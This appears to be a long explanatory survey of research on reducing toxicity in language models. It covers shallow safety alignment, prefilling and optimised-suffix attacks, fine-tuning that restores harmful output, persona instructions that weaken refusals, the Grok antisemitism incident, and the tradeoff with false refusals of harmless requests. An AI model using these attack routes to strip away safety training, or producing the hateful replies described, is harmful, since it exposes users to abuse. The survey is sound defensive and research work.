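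Llama 2-Chat began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues forced the Llama 2 base model, which had no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Refusals on the web usually continue as refusals, so a base model has already learned to continue one.

Safety training can therefore succeed on ordinary tests by changing little more than the opening of the reply. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. They gave the chat and base models the same harmful answers and measured how much the models' predictions differed at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would. Llama 2-Chat produced harmful text 42% of the time when given the first five tokens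 of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when given the first 40.

The training methods make this likely. In SFT, nobody naturally writes an example that starts with abuse and then switches to a refusal. RLHF corrects only what the chat model writes itself. Once the model opens nearly every reply to a risky prompt with a refusal, it rarely writes a bad start, so RLHF has few chances to correct what follows one.

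Qi and colleagues propose supplying those missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time they trained Llama 2-Chat to refuse straight away, and half the time to refuse after up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They mixed in harmless requests, with the model's earlier answers, to preserve its other behaviour. After this training, supplying the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer worked 4.5% of the time. An attack that adds an optimised string of text to the request succeeded 19% of the time on one test set, down from 66%. The model became only slightly less useful, winning 49.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8%.

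Qi and colleagues measured compliance with many kinds of harmful requests, not toxicity. Their finding applies most directly when a user asks for abusive text, because the model is then expected to refuse. It is less relevant to an insult in the middle of an otherwise helpful answer, because such an answer would not be expected to open with a refusal.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, though it cites Qi and colleagues for this rather than a new survey of models. It proposes keeping the intervention early but making it sturdier. The model first assesses the request, then produces a token that records its decision, and that decision controls the rest of the reply. In this design, the trained model differs from an unaligned one throughout the assessment, not just in the first few tokens.

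### How fine-tuning can bring toxicity back

Businesses often fine-tune a finished chat model for their own purposes, such as customer support. If safety training has only superficially suppressed the old behaviour, further training can bring it back. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat on a small set of harmful answers raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9%. The fine-tuning most changed the model's predictions for the first few tokens of a reply, which helps explain why so little training was enough.

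Harmless data can have a similar effect. Fine-tuning on summaries of conversations raised Llama 2-Chat's rate of harmful replies to 23.4%, while fine-tuning on school mathematics raised it only to 3.3%. The tested version of Gemma hardly changed in either case. Developers therefore can't assume that a model is still safe just because its new training data contained nothing offensive.

Qi and colleagues reduced the damage by strongly penalising changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens. With this constraint, Llama 2-Chat's rate of harmful replies was 4.6% after training on the harmful answers and 3.2% after training on the summaries. The model learned to summarise almost as well as without the constraint, but its accuracy in mathematics was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% without it. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose the constraint on its customers,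 but someone who downloads an open model can leave it out.

A different problem arises when the new training data is itself toxic. Conversations collected from public forums often contain abuse, and an attacker can add more on purpose. Earlier work found that a chatbot could learn to be toxic when only 1% of its training examples were. Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimus*, designed a defence that has three parts:

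- A chat model that has already had safety training reads each conversation in the new data and answers yes or no to whether it is safe to write the next turn. If it gives "no" a probability of at least 50%, the program flags the conversation as toxic.
- The program replaces the flagged reply with a stock answer or with a sympathetic one that another safety-trained model writes for that conversation. The developer then fine-tunes the chatbot on the repaired data.
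- The developer trains the chatbot with DPO, using the replacements as the preferred replies and the original toxic ones as the rejected replies.

The defence includes DPO because the classifier will miss some toxic examples, and the chatbot will learn from them during fine-tuning. Cheruvu and colleagues report that the defence still reduced toxicity when they used a biased classifier whose recall, the share of toxic examples it catches, had fallen by up to 85% for one category of abuse. This is an important advantage over simple filtering, which does nothing to counteract the examples it misses. Their own classifier outperformed the services from OpenAI and Perspective by up to 28.4%.

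Optimus protects only against toxicity in the fine-tuning data. Cheruvu and colleagues state that they do not try to preserve a model's earlier safety training, so Optimus does not address the loss of safety that Qi and colleagues found after fine-tuning on harmless data.

### Erasing toxic representations

If DPO leaves the ability to write toxic text in place, a more ambitious aim is to remove the internal features that ability depends on. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, February 2026) introduces a method for this called REPO. Like DPO, REPO learns from pairs of harmless and toxic continuations, but it tries to make the model's internal states for the two impossible to tell apart rather than changing their probabilities directly.

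The method attaches a small second network to the model's last layer. This network reads the internal state at each token and predicts whether it comes from a toxic or a harmless continuation. The second network trains to predict correctly, while the language model trains to make it fail. The language model minimises

α × *L*_keep − (1 − α) × *L*_detect

where *L*_detect is the second network's prediction error and α sets the balance between the two aims. *L*_keep measures how far the model's predictions on harmless text have moved from those of the original model. Without it, the language model could fool the second network by making all its internal states equally useless.

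The last internal state determines the next word, so if a model's states after a toxic opening match those after a harmless one, it should have no particular tendency to continue the abuse. Sepahvand and colleagues found that REPO's changes were larger than DPO's but mostly affected toxic tokens in the later layers. When they averaged the states over several tokens before the second network read them, the changes spread to neighbouring words and the results got worse.

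They tested REPO on two sizes of GPT-2 and on Gemma 2B, using the pairs that Lee and colleagues made. The table compares average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts after DPO and REPO, and then after four attempts to bring the toxicity back.

| | GPT-2 medium, DPO | GPT-2 medium, REPO | Gemma 2B, DPO | Gemma 2B, REPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| After detoxification | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.215 |
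| Fine-tuned on 10 toxic examples | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 0.257 |
| Fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless examples | 0.237 | 0.207 | 0.304 | 0.216 |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | 0.660 | 0.208 | 0.269 | 0.217 |
| Detoxifying shift removed | 0.315 | 0.308 | 0.248 | 0.217 |

REPO had only a small advantage over DPO before the attacks. The difference was clearest when the attack used optimised text, which made the DPO version of GPT-2 more toxic than the original model but had almost no effect on the REPO version. Neither method lowered Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge.

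"Erasure" is still too strong a word for these results. Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples brought back some of the toxicity in both REPO models. The last row shows an attack that measures the average difference between the original and detoxified models' internal states, then cancels it while the model writes. In GPT-2 medium, this raised REPO's toxicity by 0.102 and DPO's by 0.091, so REPO was no more resistant than DPO. In Gemma, REPO resisted the attack almost completely.

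The largest model in these tests has 2 billion parameters, and all three are base models that continue a piece of text. The results do not show whether the method would work in a large chat model or survive longer fine-tuning. A chat model also has to recognise abuse to moderate a forum or support someone being bullied. REPO might weaken that ability because it removes differences between toxic and harmless text from the model's last layer. A general knowledge test would probably not reveal the loss.

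### Toxic text in pretraining

Developers could also try to prevent the ability from forming by removing toxic text from the original training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that this can make later detoxification harder. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on the same amount of filtered web text from C4 plus different shares of posts, from 0% to 25%, from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse.

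More 4chan text generally made the base models more toxic. With 10% of the data from 4chan, the average Perspective score on ToxiGen prompts was 49.5 out of 100, compared with 41.4 for the model trained only on C4. After DPO, the model trained with 4chan text was less toxic, scoring 27.5 compared with 38.9 for the C4-only model. On RealToxicityPrompts, the scores after DPO were 13.0 and 29.7. The benefit of adding 4chan text levelled off at 10% to 15% and shrank at 20%. With SFT alone, it was very small.

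Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than independent directions, so some overlap, and a rare concept is more likely to overlap with unrelated ones. Pushing the model away from toxicity then disturbs those concepts too. The researchers first reproduced this overlap in a tiny artificial model, where a rare pattern became more distinct as they added examples of it. In OLMo, simple classifiers reading the model's internal activations recognised toxic text more accurately when OLMo's training data had included 4chan. Adding toxic data is roughly the opposite of REPO's approach, since it makes toxicity easier to distinguish inside the model so that later training can target it.

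Meta had similarly reported in 2023, in its work on Llama 2, that models trained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer examples to become acceptably safe. It did no additional filtering of Llama 2's training data for toxicity, and a classifier rated about 0.2% of the documents in a sample as probably toxic. Meta also wanted the model to be useful for detecting hate speech, and wanted to avoid accidentally removing text about minorities, as earlier filters had done.

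The experiment by Li and colleagues is better evidence than Meta's observation because they changed only the amount of toxic text. But 10% from 4chan is a very large share, and they trained their models on at most 26 billion tokens, far fewer than a commercial model uses. They recommend that developers find a suitable share by experiment. Adding toxic text makes the base model more toxic, so anyone who uses that model without further training, or later undoes the training, would be worse off than with a model trained on filtered data.

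## How far toxicity falls after training

Li and colleagues trained small models for their experiment. For the chat models that people use, most figures come from the developers, and they range from a 25% reduction for InstructGPT to almost 100% for Llama 2-Chat. Much of that gap comes from differences in the tests the developers chose and the behaviour they were training for. Few of the figures measure the effect of RLHF alone, because developers usually compare a finished chat model with its base model, which has had neither SFT nor RLHF.

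### InstructGPT's 25%

Ouyang and colleagues compared three models with 175 billion parameters: GPT-3, GPT-3 after SFT, and InstructGPT, which had both SFT and RLHF. Each model continued sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, with and without an instruction to be respectful. Perspective scored the continuations, and labellers also rated those for 1,729 of the prompts. The labellers judged how toxic each continuation was, both in absolute terms and given the prompt, and how well it followed from the prompt. They also recorded which model's text they preferred.

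When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Its average Perspective score was only 16% lower, at 0.196 compared with 0.233, because harmless text also scores above zero. For example, if harmless continuations average 0.1 and toxic ones 0.7, cutting the toxic share by a quarter, from 22% to 16.5%, lowers the overall average by 14%, from 0.232 to 0.199. Both models' scores are higher than usual for this dataset because Ouyang and colleagues picked prompts evenly from the whole toxicity scale.

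Without the instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. Its toxicity score averaged 0.234 and GPT-3's averaged 0.231, and the labellers also found the two models about equally toxic. When the researchers told the models to be biased, InstructGPT was more toxic, averaging 0.400 to GPT-3's 0.285, and it wrote very toxic text even after mild prompts.

The labellers rated the SFT model the least toxic of the three, but they also liked its text least and thought it followed least well from the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model often wrote very short or degenerate replies. An empty reply is never toxic, so a toxicity figure is hard to interpret without a measure of quality.

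These tests used prompts that researchers had chosen for their toxicity. Ouyang and colleagues also had labellers check replies to ordinary customer prompts for sexual or violent content and for anything that denigrated a protected group. Such replies were too rare for the researchers to find a statistically significant difference between the models. The labellers judged InstructGPT's replies more suitable for a customer assistant and preferred them to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Training therefore greatly improved the general quality of replies, but it reduced toxicity only when someone asked the model to be respectful.

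The training did not reduce stereotyping either. One test, CrowS-Pairs, measures how evenly a model divides its probability between two sentences that can reveal a bias. A score of 1 means no preference. GPT-3 scored 0.410 and InstructGPT 0.413. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT scored 0.243, further from neutral than GPT-3's 0.362 with the same instruction. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in these preferences and think the instructed models became more certain of their choices, whether or not those were stereotypical.

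### What each training stage contributed

Ouyang and colleagues published scores for the intermediate models, so InstructGPT is one of the few cases where outsiders can separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT. The table shows average Perspective scores for the largest models. The last row is InstructGPT itself, whose developers mixed some ordinary web text into the reinforcement learning.

| Model | No instruction | Told to be respectful | Told to be biased |
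|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| After SFT | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| After SFT and PPO | 0.228 | 0.205 | 0.427 |
| After SFT and PPO with web text | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

With the respectful instruction, average toxicity fell by 0.037 over all of training. SFT accounts for 0.034 of that, so reinforcement learning added almost nothing. Results for the smaller models were inconsistent. At 1.3 billion parameters, reinforcement learning with web text contributed about half of the fall, but at 6 billion it reversed part of SFT's reduction.

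Without an instruction, average toxicity followed the same pattern at all three model sizes. SFT lowered it, PPO raised it again, and mixing in web text raised it a little further, roughly back to GPT-3's level. The web text could explain some of the rise, since it exposes the model again to the kind of writing GPT-3 learned from, but not all of it, because the scores had already risen under PPO alone. The differences are one or two hundredths, published without error ranges, so the safest reading is that RLHF gave no reduction beyond SFT on this test.

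The effect is much larger in the last column, where the models were told to be biased. Reinforcement learning raised the average score there from 0.256 to 0.400, and doubled the 6-billion-parameter model's score from 0.250 to 0.512. RLHF seems to have made InstructGPT better at doing what it was told, whether that made its replies more or less toxic. This fits OpenAI's instruction to its labellers to put helpfulness first.

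### The same method with comparisons about harm

Preference training can have a much larger effect when the comparisons are about toxicity. Yang and colleagues applied DPO to four base models without any SFT, using pairs in which the rejected text was toxic. Average toxicity on provocative prompts fell by between 50% and 62%, all of it due to the preference training. But the models were continuing text, not replying to users, and the researchers had built the training pairs specifically to reduce toxicity.

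For a chat assistant, the best evidence comes from Bai and colleagues, who also left out a separate SFT stage. They started from a model trained by context distillation, which teaches a model to behave as if every conversation began with the same instructions. They consider context distillation much closer to ordinary prompting than to SFT. They then used only reinforcement learning, so changes in behaviour are easier to attribute to RLHF than with InstructGPT.

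The researchers used RLHF to train some models on helpfulness comparisons alone and others on comparisons about both helpfulness and harm. Crowdworkers compared the models' replies, and the researchers turned their choices into separate Elo ratings, as in chess, for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers found the helpfulness-only models far easier to provoke into harmful replies. The models trained on both were much less harmful and still very helpful.

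The two groups of models went through the same kind of reinforcement learning, so the difference must come mainly from the comparisons used in training. Bai and colleagues write that perhaps the main contrast between InstructGPT and their own work is InstructGPT's lack of harmlessness training. This probably best explains InstructGPT's small improvement, since few of OpenAI's comparisons concerned abuse.

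The harmlessness rating covers more than toxicity, because crowdworkers tried to elicit help with crimes such as bank robbery as well as abusive language. It is also an Elo rating, which ranks models against one another, so it doesn't measure how often any of them gives a toxic reply.

Bai and colleagues also measured the sentiment of text about different races and religions. RLHF made the text more positive about every group but did not remove the differences between groups. It made the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters less harmful while also improving their scores on standard tests without worked examples, but the smallest models' scores fell.

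### Llama 2-Chat's near-total reduction

Touvron and colleagues reported the largest drop. On ToxiGen prompts, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model gave toxic output 24.60% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the finished chat model.

Meta applied SFT, several rounds of rejection sampling, PPO and context distillation between those two measurements, so the figures show the combined effect. Any of the earlier steps could have caused most of the reduction. Qi and colleagues eliminated most of a Llama 2 base model's harmful replies without any training, by forcing each reply to open with a refusal. SFT on a modest number of refusals could teach a model to open its replies that way. RLHF would then have had little toxicity left to remove on an easy test.

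The size of the drop also depends on how toxic the base model was. If Meta had filtered Llama 2's pretraining data further for toxicity, the base model would probably have started below 24.60%, and the drop would have looked smaller even if the finished model were the same.

Meta's red-teaming results are less dramatic. Each person testing the 7-billion-parameter chat model at first found an average of 1.8 prompts per hour that drew a reply in breach of Meta's rules. After several rounds of testing and further training, that rate fell to 0.45 per hour. This 75% reduction covers every kind of violation, not only toxicity.

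This comparison uses successive versions of a chat model, so the baseline had already had some safety training. Testers also change their approach when an attack fails, whereas the ToxiGen prompts stay the same. For a company worried about hostile users, the time a person needs to break the model is probably the more useful measure. But it depends on the testers, who may improve with practice or run out of ideas between rounds.

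### Why both 25% and almost 100% can be right

The two headline figures measure different things, partly because the tasks differed. InstructGPT received the first half of a sentence and had to complete it. If that half was hostile, a faithful completion was likely to be hostile too. A chat model that treats a demeaning statement as a message can decline to go along with it, and a polite refusal scores close to zero however vile the statement was. If a model that gave toxic replies to 24.6% of prompts learned to refuse 96% of them and otherwise behaved as before, its rate would fall to about 1%. To reach 0.01% this way, it would have to refuse all but about one prompt in 2,500.

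Refusal was also closer to Meta's goal, whereas OpenAI had put off training InstructGPT to refuse. Changing only the instruction raised InstructGPT's average toxicity from 0.196 to 0.400, a larger difference than the one between GPT-3 and InstructGPT in any column of the table.

The size of the reduction also depends on the statistic. Meta reported the share of outputs that counted as toxic, which can fall to zero, but harmless text keeps an average Perspective score above zero. With the scores assumed earlier, removing every toxic continuation would lower GPT-3's average from 0.232 to 0.1, a reduction of 57%. InstructGPT's 16% reduction and Llama 2-Chat's 99.9% reduction therefore have different upper limits.

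Very low rates are also less precise than they look. If a developer tests 10,000 replies and finds one that is toxic, the measured rate is 0.01%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.06%. Real users rarely send prompts like ToxiGen's, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be lower, but the test can't measure how much lower.

In an independent test by Zhang and colleagues, three versions of Llama 3 gave toxic output for more than a third of ToxiGen prompts before any detoxification, compared with the 0.01% Meta reported for Llama 2-Chat. Llama is very unlikely to have become thousands of times more toxic in one generation. Zhang and colleagues tested smaller models and had them continue statements, which gave the models no request to refuse. Their result suggests that Meta's near-zero figure applies to a certain way of using the model, not to the model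 in general.

### Hate and harassment figures for OpenAI's recent models

In 2026, developers mostly publish these results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Developers have largely replaced toxicity scores with the share of replies that comply with their own content policies. These policies cover hate or harassment, which overlap with toxicity but don't include milder rudeness.

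Recent models have for some time scored too high on the simpler tests to be distinguished by their results. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is 'Making AI Models More Secure'*, an automatic grader gave most of OpenAI's models about 0.99 out of 1 for declining harmful prompts, including requests for hate speech. Only GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of GPT-4o scored slightly lower. OpenAI has since built a harder test from difficult conversations with real users, focusing on cases its existing models did not yet handle well.

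OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) has a table showing the share of replies from four successive models that did not break the policy on hate. For text, the hate category now includes harassment, which OpenAI used to report separately.

| Model | Difficult text conversations | Prompts with images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 92.3% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 85.2% | 98.4% |
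| GPT-5.3 Instant | 90.4% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 82.7% | 97.9% |

GPT-5.5 Instant broke the policy in 17.3% of the difficult text conversations, compared with 9.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant. This difference was not significant in OpenAI's statistical test, which is based on the prompts where one model passed and the other failed. The score for sexual content dropped less, by 5.1 percentage points, but that drop was significant. The hate test may therefore have used fewer prompts, or the two models may have failed on different ones. The four results show no steady improvement, and the newest of these models has the lowest score.

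OpenAI picked these conversations because they were hard, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use, so the result does not mean that one in six of GPT-5.5 Instant's replies is hateful. OpenAI also ran the test without the separate safeguards that operate in the finished product. The figure suggests that a model can do very well on ordinary harmful prompts and still fail regularly on difficult ones.

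A change in training may also affect the scores. OpenAI used to train its models either to help fully or to refuse outright. It changed this with GPT-5 because a focus on refusals could make models brittle when a prompt disguised its purpose. It now trains them to give what it calls safe completions, which help as much as the policy allows. A partial answer might break the policy on hate in a way that a flat refusal can't, so a model trained this way could be more useful but less likely to get a perfect score.

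OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, replied more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real users and human red-teamers, and refused fewer harmless requests. The safety claim covers all harmful requests together, so it doesn't show whether Astra gives fewer hateful replies.

### Anthropic's current figures

Anthropic's main measure is how often a model replies harmlessly to requests that break its usage policy. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported a rate of 98.76% for single requests in English, with a margin of error of 0.29 points. The rate was 99.06% when the model reasoned at length before answering and 98.45% when it did not.

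Such a total can hide a change in hateful replies. If requests for hateful content made up 5% of the test and the model's failure rate on them doubled from 2% to 4%, the total would change by only 0.1 points, well within the margin of error.

Newer models have not always scored higher. *Section 8*, an online summary of the appendix to the Claude Mythos Preview system card, gives Mythos Preview a harmless rate of 97.84%, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also added a category for illegal and controlled substances to the test, so totals from different system cards do not always cover the same requests.

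Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, gives the latest results. The model gave harmless replies to single requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5 did. Anthropic attributes the drop mainly to requests about illegal substances, so hateful replies were probably not the main cause. In longer conversations, the model improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations.

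Instructions still make a difference, as they did for InstructGPT in 2022. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the company adds safety instructions to every conversation, than through its programming interface without them. Businesses that build products on the interface may therefore see a higher rate of harmful replies than claude.ai users do.

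These 2025 and 2026 figures describe the behaviour of fully trained models, in some cases with added instructions. None compares a model with the same model before preference training. Readers could tell how much of that behaviour comes from RLHF only if developers published scores for the intermediate models on one fixed set of prompts, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT.

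## Toxic replies that remain and harmless requests refused

A model that refused every request would never give a toxic reply, so a useless model can have a low toxicity rate. Developers therefore also have to count false refusals, which are legitimate requests that a model declines because they look unsafe. Reducing toxic replies often increases false refusals, and vice versa.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 ask for abuse. One version of its model complies with 10 of those 100 and refuses 50 of the 9,900 harmless messages. A stricter version complies with 5 and refuses 200. The developer could truthfully report that the stricter version halves toxic replies, even though it also refuses 30 more harmless messages for each toxic reply it prevents.

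### Personas

Developers who build products on ChatGPT can give it instructions that apply to a whole conversation, such as to speak as a particular character. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) tested how such instructions affect the toxicity of its replies. In March 2023 they gave it 90 personas: 69 historical figures, twelve common names from six countries, and nine generic descriptions such as "a good person".

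Under each persona, ChatGPT commented on more than a hundred subjects, including countries, religions, races and professions. The main results come from requests to say something bad. The researchers sampled five replies per subject and kept the highest Perspective score. They also had each persona complete 2,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, once each. Because ChatGPT often refused, they also measured how often it answered a request for something toxic.

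| Persona | Toxicity of comments | Toxic requests answered | Toxicity of completed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| "A normal person" | 0.14 | 38% | 0.11 |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |
| Businesspeople (average) | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |
| Dictators (average) | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |

The "bad person" result is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers told the model to play someone nasty and then asked it to be nasty. It complied, much as InstructGPT had when told to be biased. The "normal person" row is more troubling, because that persona isn't malicious, yet it nearly tripled the share of toxic requests that ChatGPT answered. Speaking as someone else seems to have been enough to weaken the model's tendency to refuse. People who chat with a character in a finished product may not know what instructions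 the developer gave it.

Deshpande and colleagues also found that ChatGPT was up to three times as toxic about some groups, including certain races, as about others, whatever the persona. Part of that gap may come from the classifier, Perspective, which has tended to score text as more toxic when it names a minority. This bias can't explain the differences between personas, because every persona commented on the same subjects.

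The model they tested is more than three years old, so its scores don't show how a 2026 model would behave when told to act as "a bad person". Instructions still matter, though, and Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the company's safety instructions than without them.

### Grok in July 2025

The clearest public case involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X. In early July 2025, according to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*, Grok made sweeping claims about people with Jewish surnames, praised Adolf Hitler and spread antisemitic tropes.

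xAI had recently changed Grok's instructions. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend the company told the bot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI later gave a more specific cause. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company blamed a code update late on 7 July that had unexpectedly added a set of outdated instructions on how to interpret users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI said it had made Grok susceptible to posts on X, including extremist ones, and that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Musk's own summary was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

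In its account of its own failure, xAI blames a piece of code that it could delete rather than training, which would be much harder to fix. The account is still plausible, since Deshpande and colleagues had produced a similar change in ChatGPT with an instruction of two short sentences. But if it is right, whatever training Grok had received did not prevent these replies once the instructions changed, and instructions can only bring out what a model is able to write. Czopek thinks that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too.

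xAI's remedies mostly worked around the model. It removed the old code and published the new instructions. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes the company as saying it had also acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X. A check before posting does the same job as the separate classifier that Xu and colleagues put around BlenderBot in 2020.

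### Long arguments

What a model writes depends on the conversation itself as well as on the personas and standing instructions set beforehand. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Lancaster University linguists Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) tested whether ChatGPT answers rudeness with rudeness, as people tend to do.

The researchers used transcripts of five real quarrels over parking spaces from YouTube videos. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT the dialogue so far and asked for the most plausible response by the next speaker. They scored each response for impoliteness, giving two points for a stock insulting phrase, one for each insulting word, and one for addressing the target as "you", then adjusted the score for length. The word "idiot" alone scores three before that adjustment because it counts as both an insulting word and a stock phrase.

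ChatGPT was about half a point milder per turn than the people. But it grew ruder as the quarrels went on, by roughly one point every 15 turns, and in one dispute it threatened to scratch the other driver's car. It also used sarcasm and other indirect insults more often, in 27% of its turns compared with 9% of the human ones. When a man threatened violence, the real bystander swore at him, while ChatGPT's bystander said, "real tough guy, aren't you?"

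Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that the memory of a hostile conversation can override a model's safety training. They call this a moral dilemma built into such models, because developers train them both to resemble people and to behave better than people.

The experiment does not support quite so strong a conclusion. The researchers asked ChatGPT for a plausible line for an angry motorist, much as a scriptwriter might, and nobody insulted ChatGPT itself. A model that predicted the quarrels perfectly would get ruder as the people did. The researchers say they asked ChatGPT to respond rather than to reproduce the human conversation, but their wording still required it to guess what a given speaker would say. A direct test would have users abuse the model over many turns and score its replies. The increase over 15 turns was also small, at a third of the value of one "idiot", and part of any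 increase could come from longer replies, since length counts towards the score.

An OpenAI spokesperson raised a different objection, telling Euronews that the conversations came from GPT-4o, which is no longer available, and that the company had since made its models more reliable in long conversations (Desmarais, 2026, *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*). The result is therefore weaker evidence about current products, though the statement as reported gave no figures for the improvement.

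The finding about sarcasm may prove more useful than the one about threats. Sarcastic replies contain few of the words that toxicity classifiers detect, so a model that has switched from swearing to sarcasm could score much better on an automatic test than users would rate it. Tantucci and Culpeper also asked ChatGPT to justify each reply, and it tended to present sarcasm as a way to avoid escalation. These justifications are also generated text and may not necessarily describe what produced the reply, but they were partly right in this case, since less impolite turns did tend to follow the indirect insults.

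### Languages other than English

Much of the evidence so far comes from English. Developers would need far more labellers to collect toxicity comparisons in every language, but Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found that this may be unnecessary.

In one study, researchers used DPO to train six multilingual or mostly English models on the 24,576 English pairs that Lee and colleagues made for GPT-2. They then tested the models on toxic sentence openings in 17 languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Russian. Professional translators produced some of these openings, and others were written to provoke toxic text in a particular language. The table gives the share of openings for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over the languages.

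| Model | Before DPO | After DPO in English |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less. The researchers think this is very likely because they trained less than 2% of the parameters in the four larger models, to save computation, but all the parameters in the two small ones.

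Li, Yong and Bach found neurons in mGPT that promote toxic words in several languages and respond to toxic prompts in any of them. DPO in English reduces toxicity in other languages too because it makes these shared neurons less active. The effect was weakest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The researchers suspect that mGPT represents these languages less like English because it saw less text in them. A model's accuracy at matching sentences with their translations predicted how far the detoxification would carry over.

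The training raised perplexity in all six models and made their text less varied, especially in the larger ones. Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed in the one model and four languages that the researchers checked.

These results apply to continuing a piece of text, and safety training does not always carry over to other languages so well. Li, Yong and Bach cite several earlier studies in which models trained mainly in English to refuse malicious instructions often failed to refuse them in other languages, even in Chinese, which has plenty of training text. One possible reason is that lowering the probability of abusive words needs only the shared neurons, whereas refusing a request also requires the model to identify what the user wants. After English training, a chat model could therefore insult people less in Korean but still write a Korean insult on request.

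Perspective scored the text in all 17 languages. It can miss abuse in Hindi, so toxic Hindi text may be more common than measured, both before and after training.

### Prejudice without toxic words

A model can also demean people without writing anything a toxicity test would catch. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for prejudice against speakers of African American English. They borrowed a technique from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and describe each speaker, so any difference in the descriptions must come from the dialect.

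In their version, a language model read a tweet in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or the same tweet in standard American English. It then predicted an adjective to describe the writer. The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers used 2,019 such pairs, as well as unmatched tweets in each dialect.

To see what human feedback changes, researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, a successor trained with RLHF. They took the five adjectives each model associated most strongly with Black people and averaged people's ratings of how favourable those words are, on a scale from −2 to 2.

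| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names the race | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt gives only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

When the prompt named African Americans, the top adjectives changed from words like "aggressive" and "lazy" to words like "brilliant" and "passionate". When the prompt gave only the dialect, GPT-3.5's top adjectives were still "lazy", "aggressive", "dirty", "rude" and "suspicious", and the small rise in the score was not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches a model to conceal racism it still has. A less loaded explanation is that labellers penalise what they can see, and few comparisons would have shown them how a model judges a writer's character from grammar alone, so the reward model had little relevant data.

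Such judgements could do more harm than an insult. Hofmann and colleagues asked models to give verdicts in hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a single tweet. Across the models tested, they convicted the defendant 68.7% of the time if the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, and employers already use automated systems to screen job applicants.

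GPT-3.5 may differ from GPT-3 in more than its human feedback, so a cleaner test changes only the preference training. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, did this with Llama 3 8B and the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from Bai and colleagues. For each trait, they calculated the average over all tweets of

log(probability of the trait after the African American English version / probability after the standard version)

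If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after one version and 1% after the other, the score is log 2, or 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference. The researchers then plotted these scores against how favourable each trait is.

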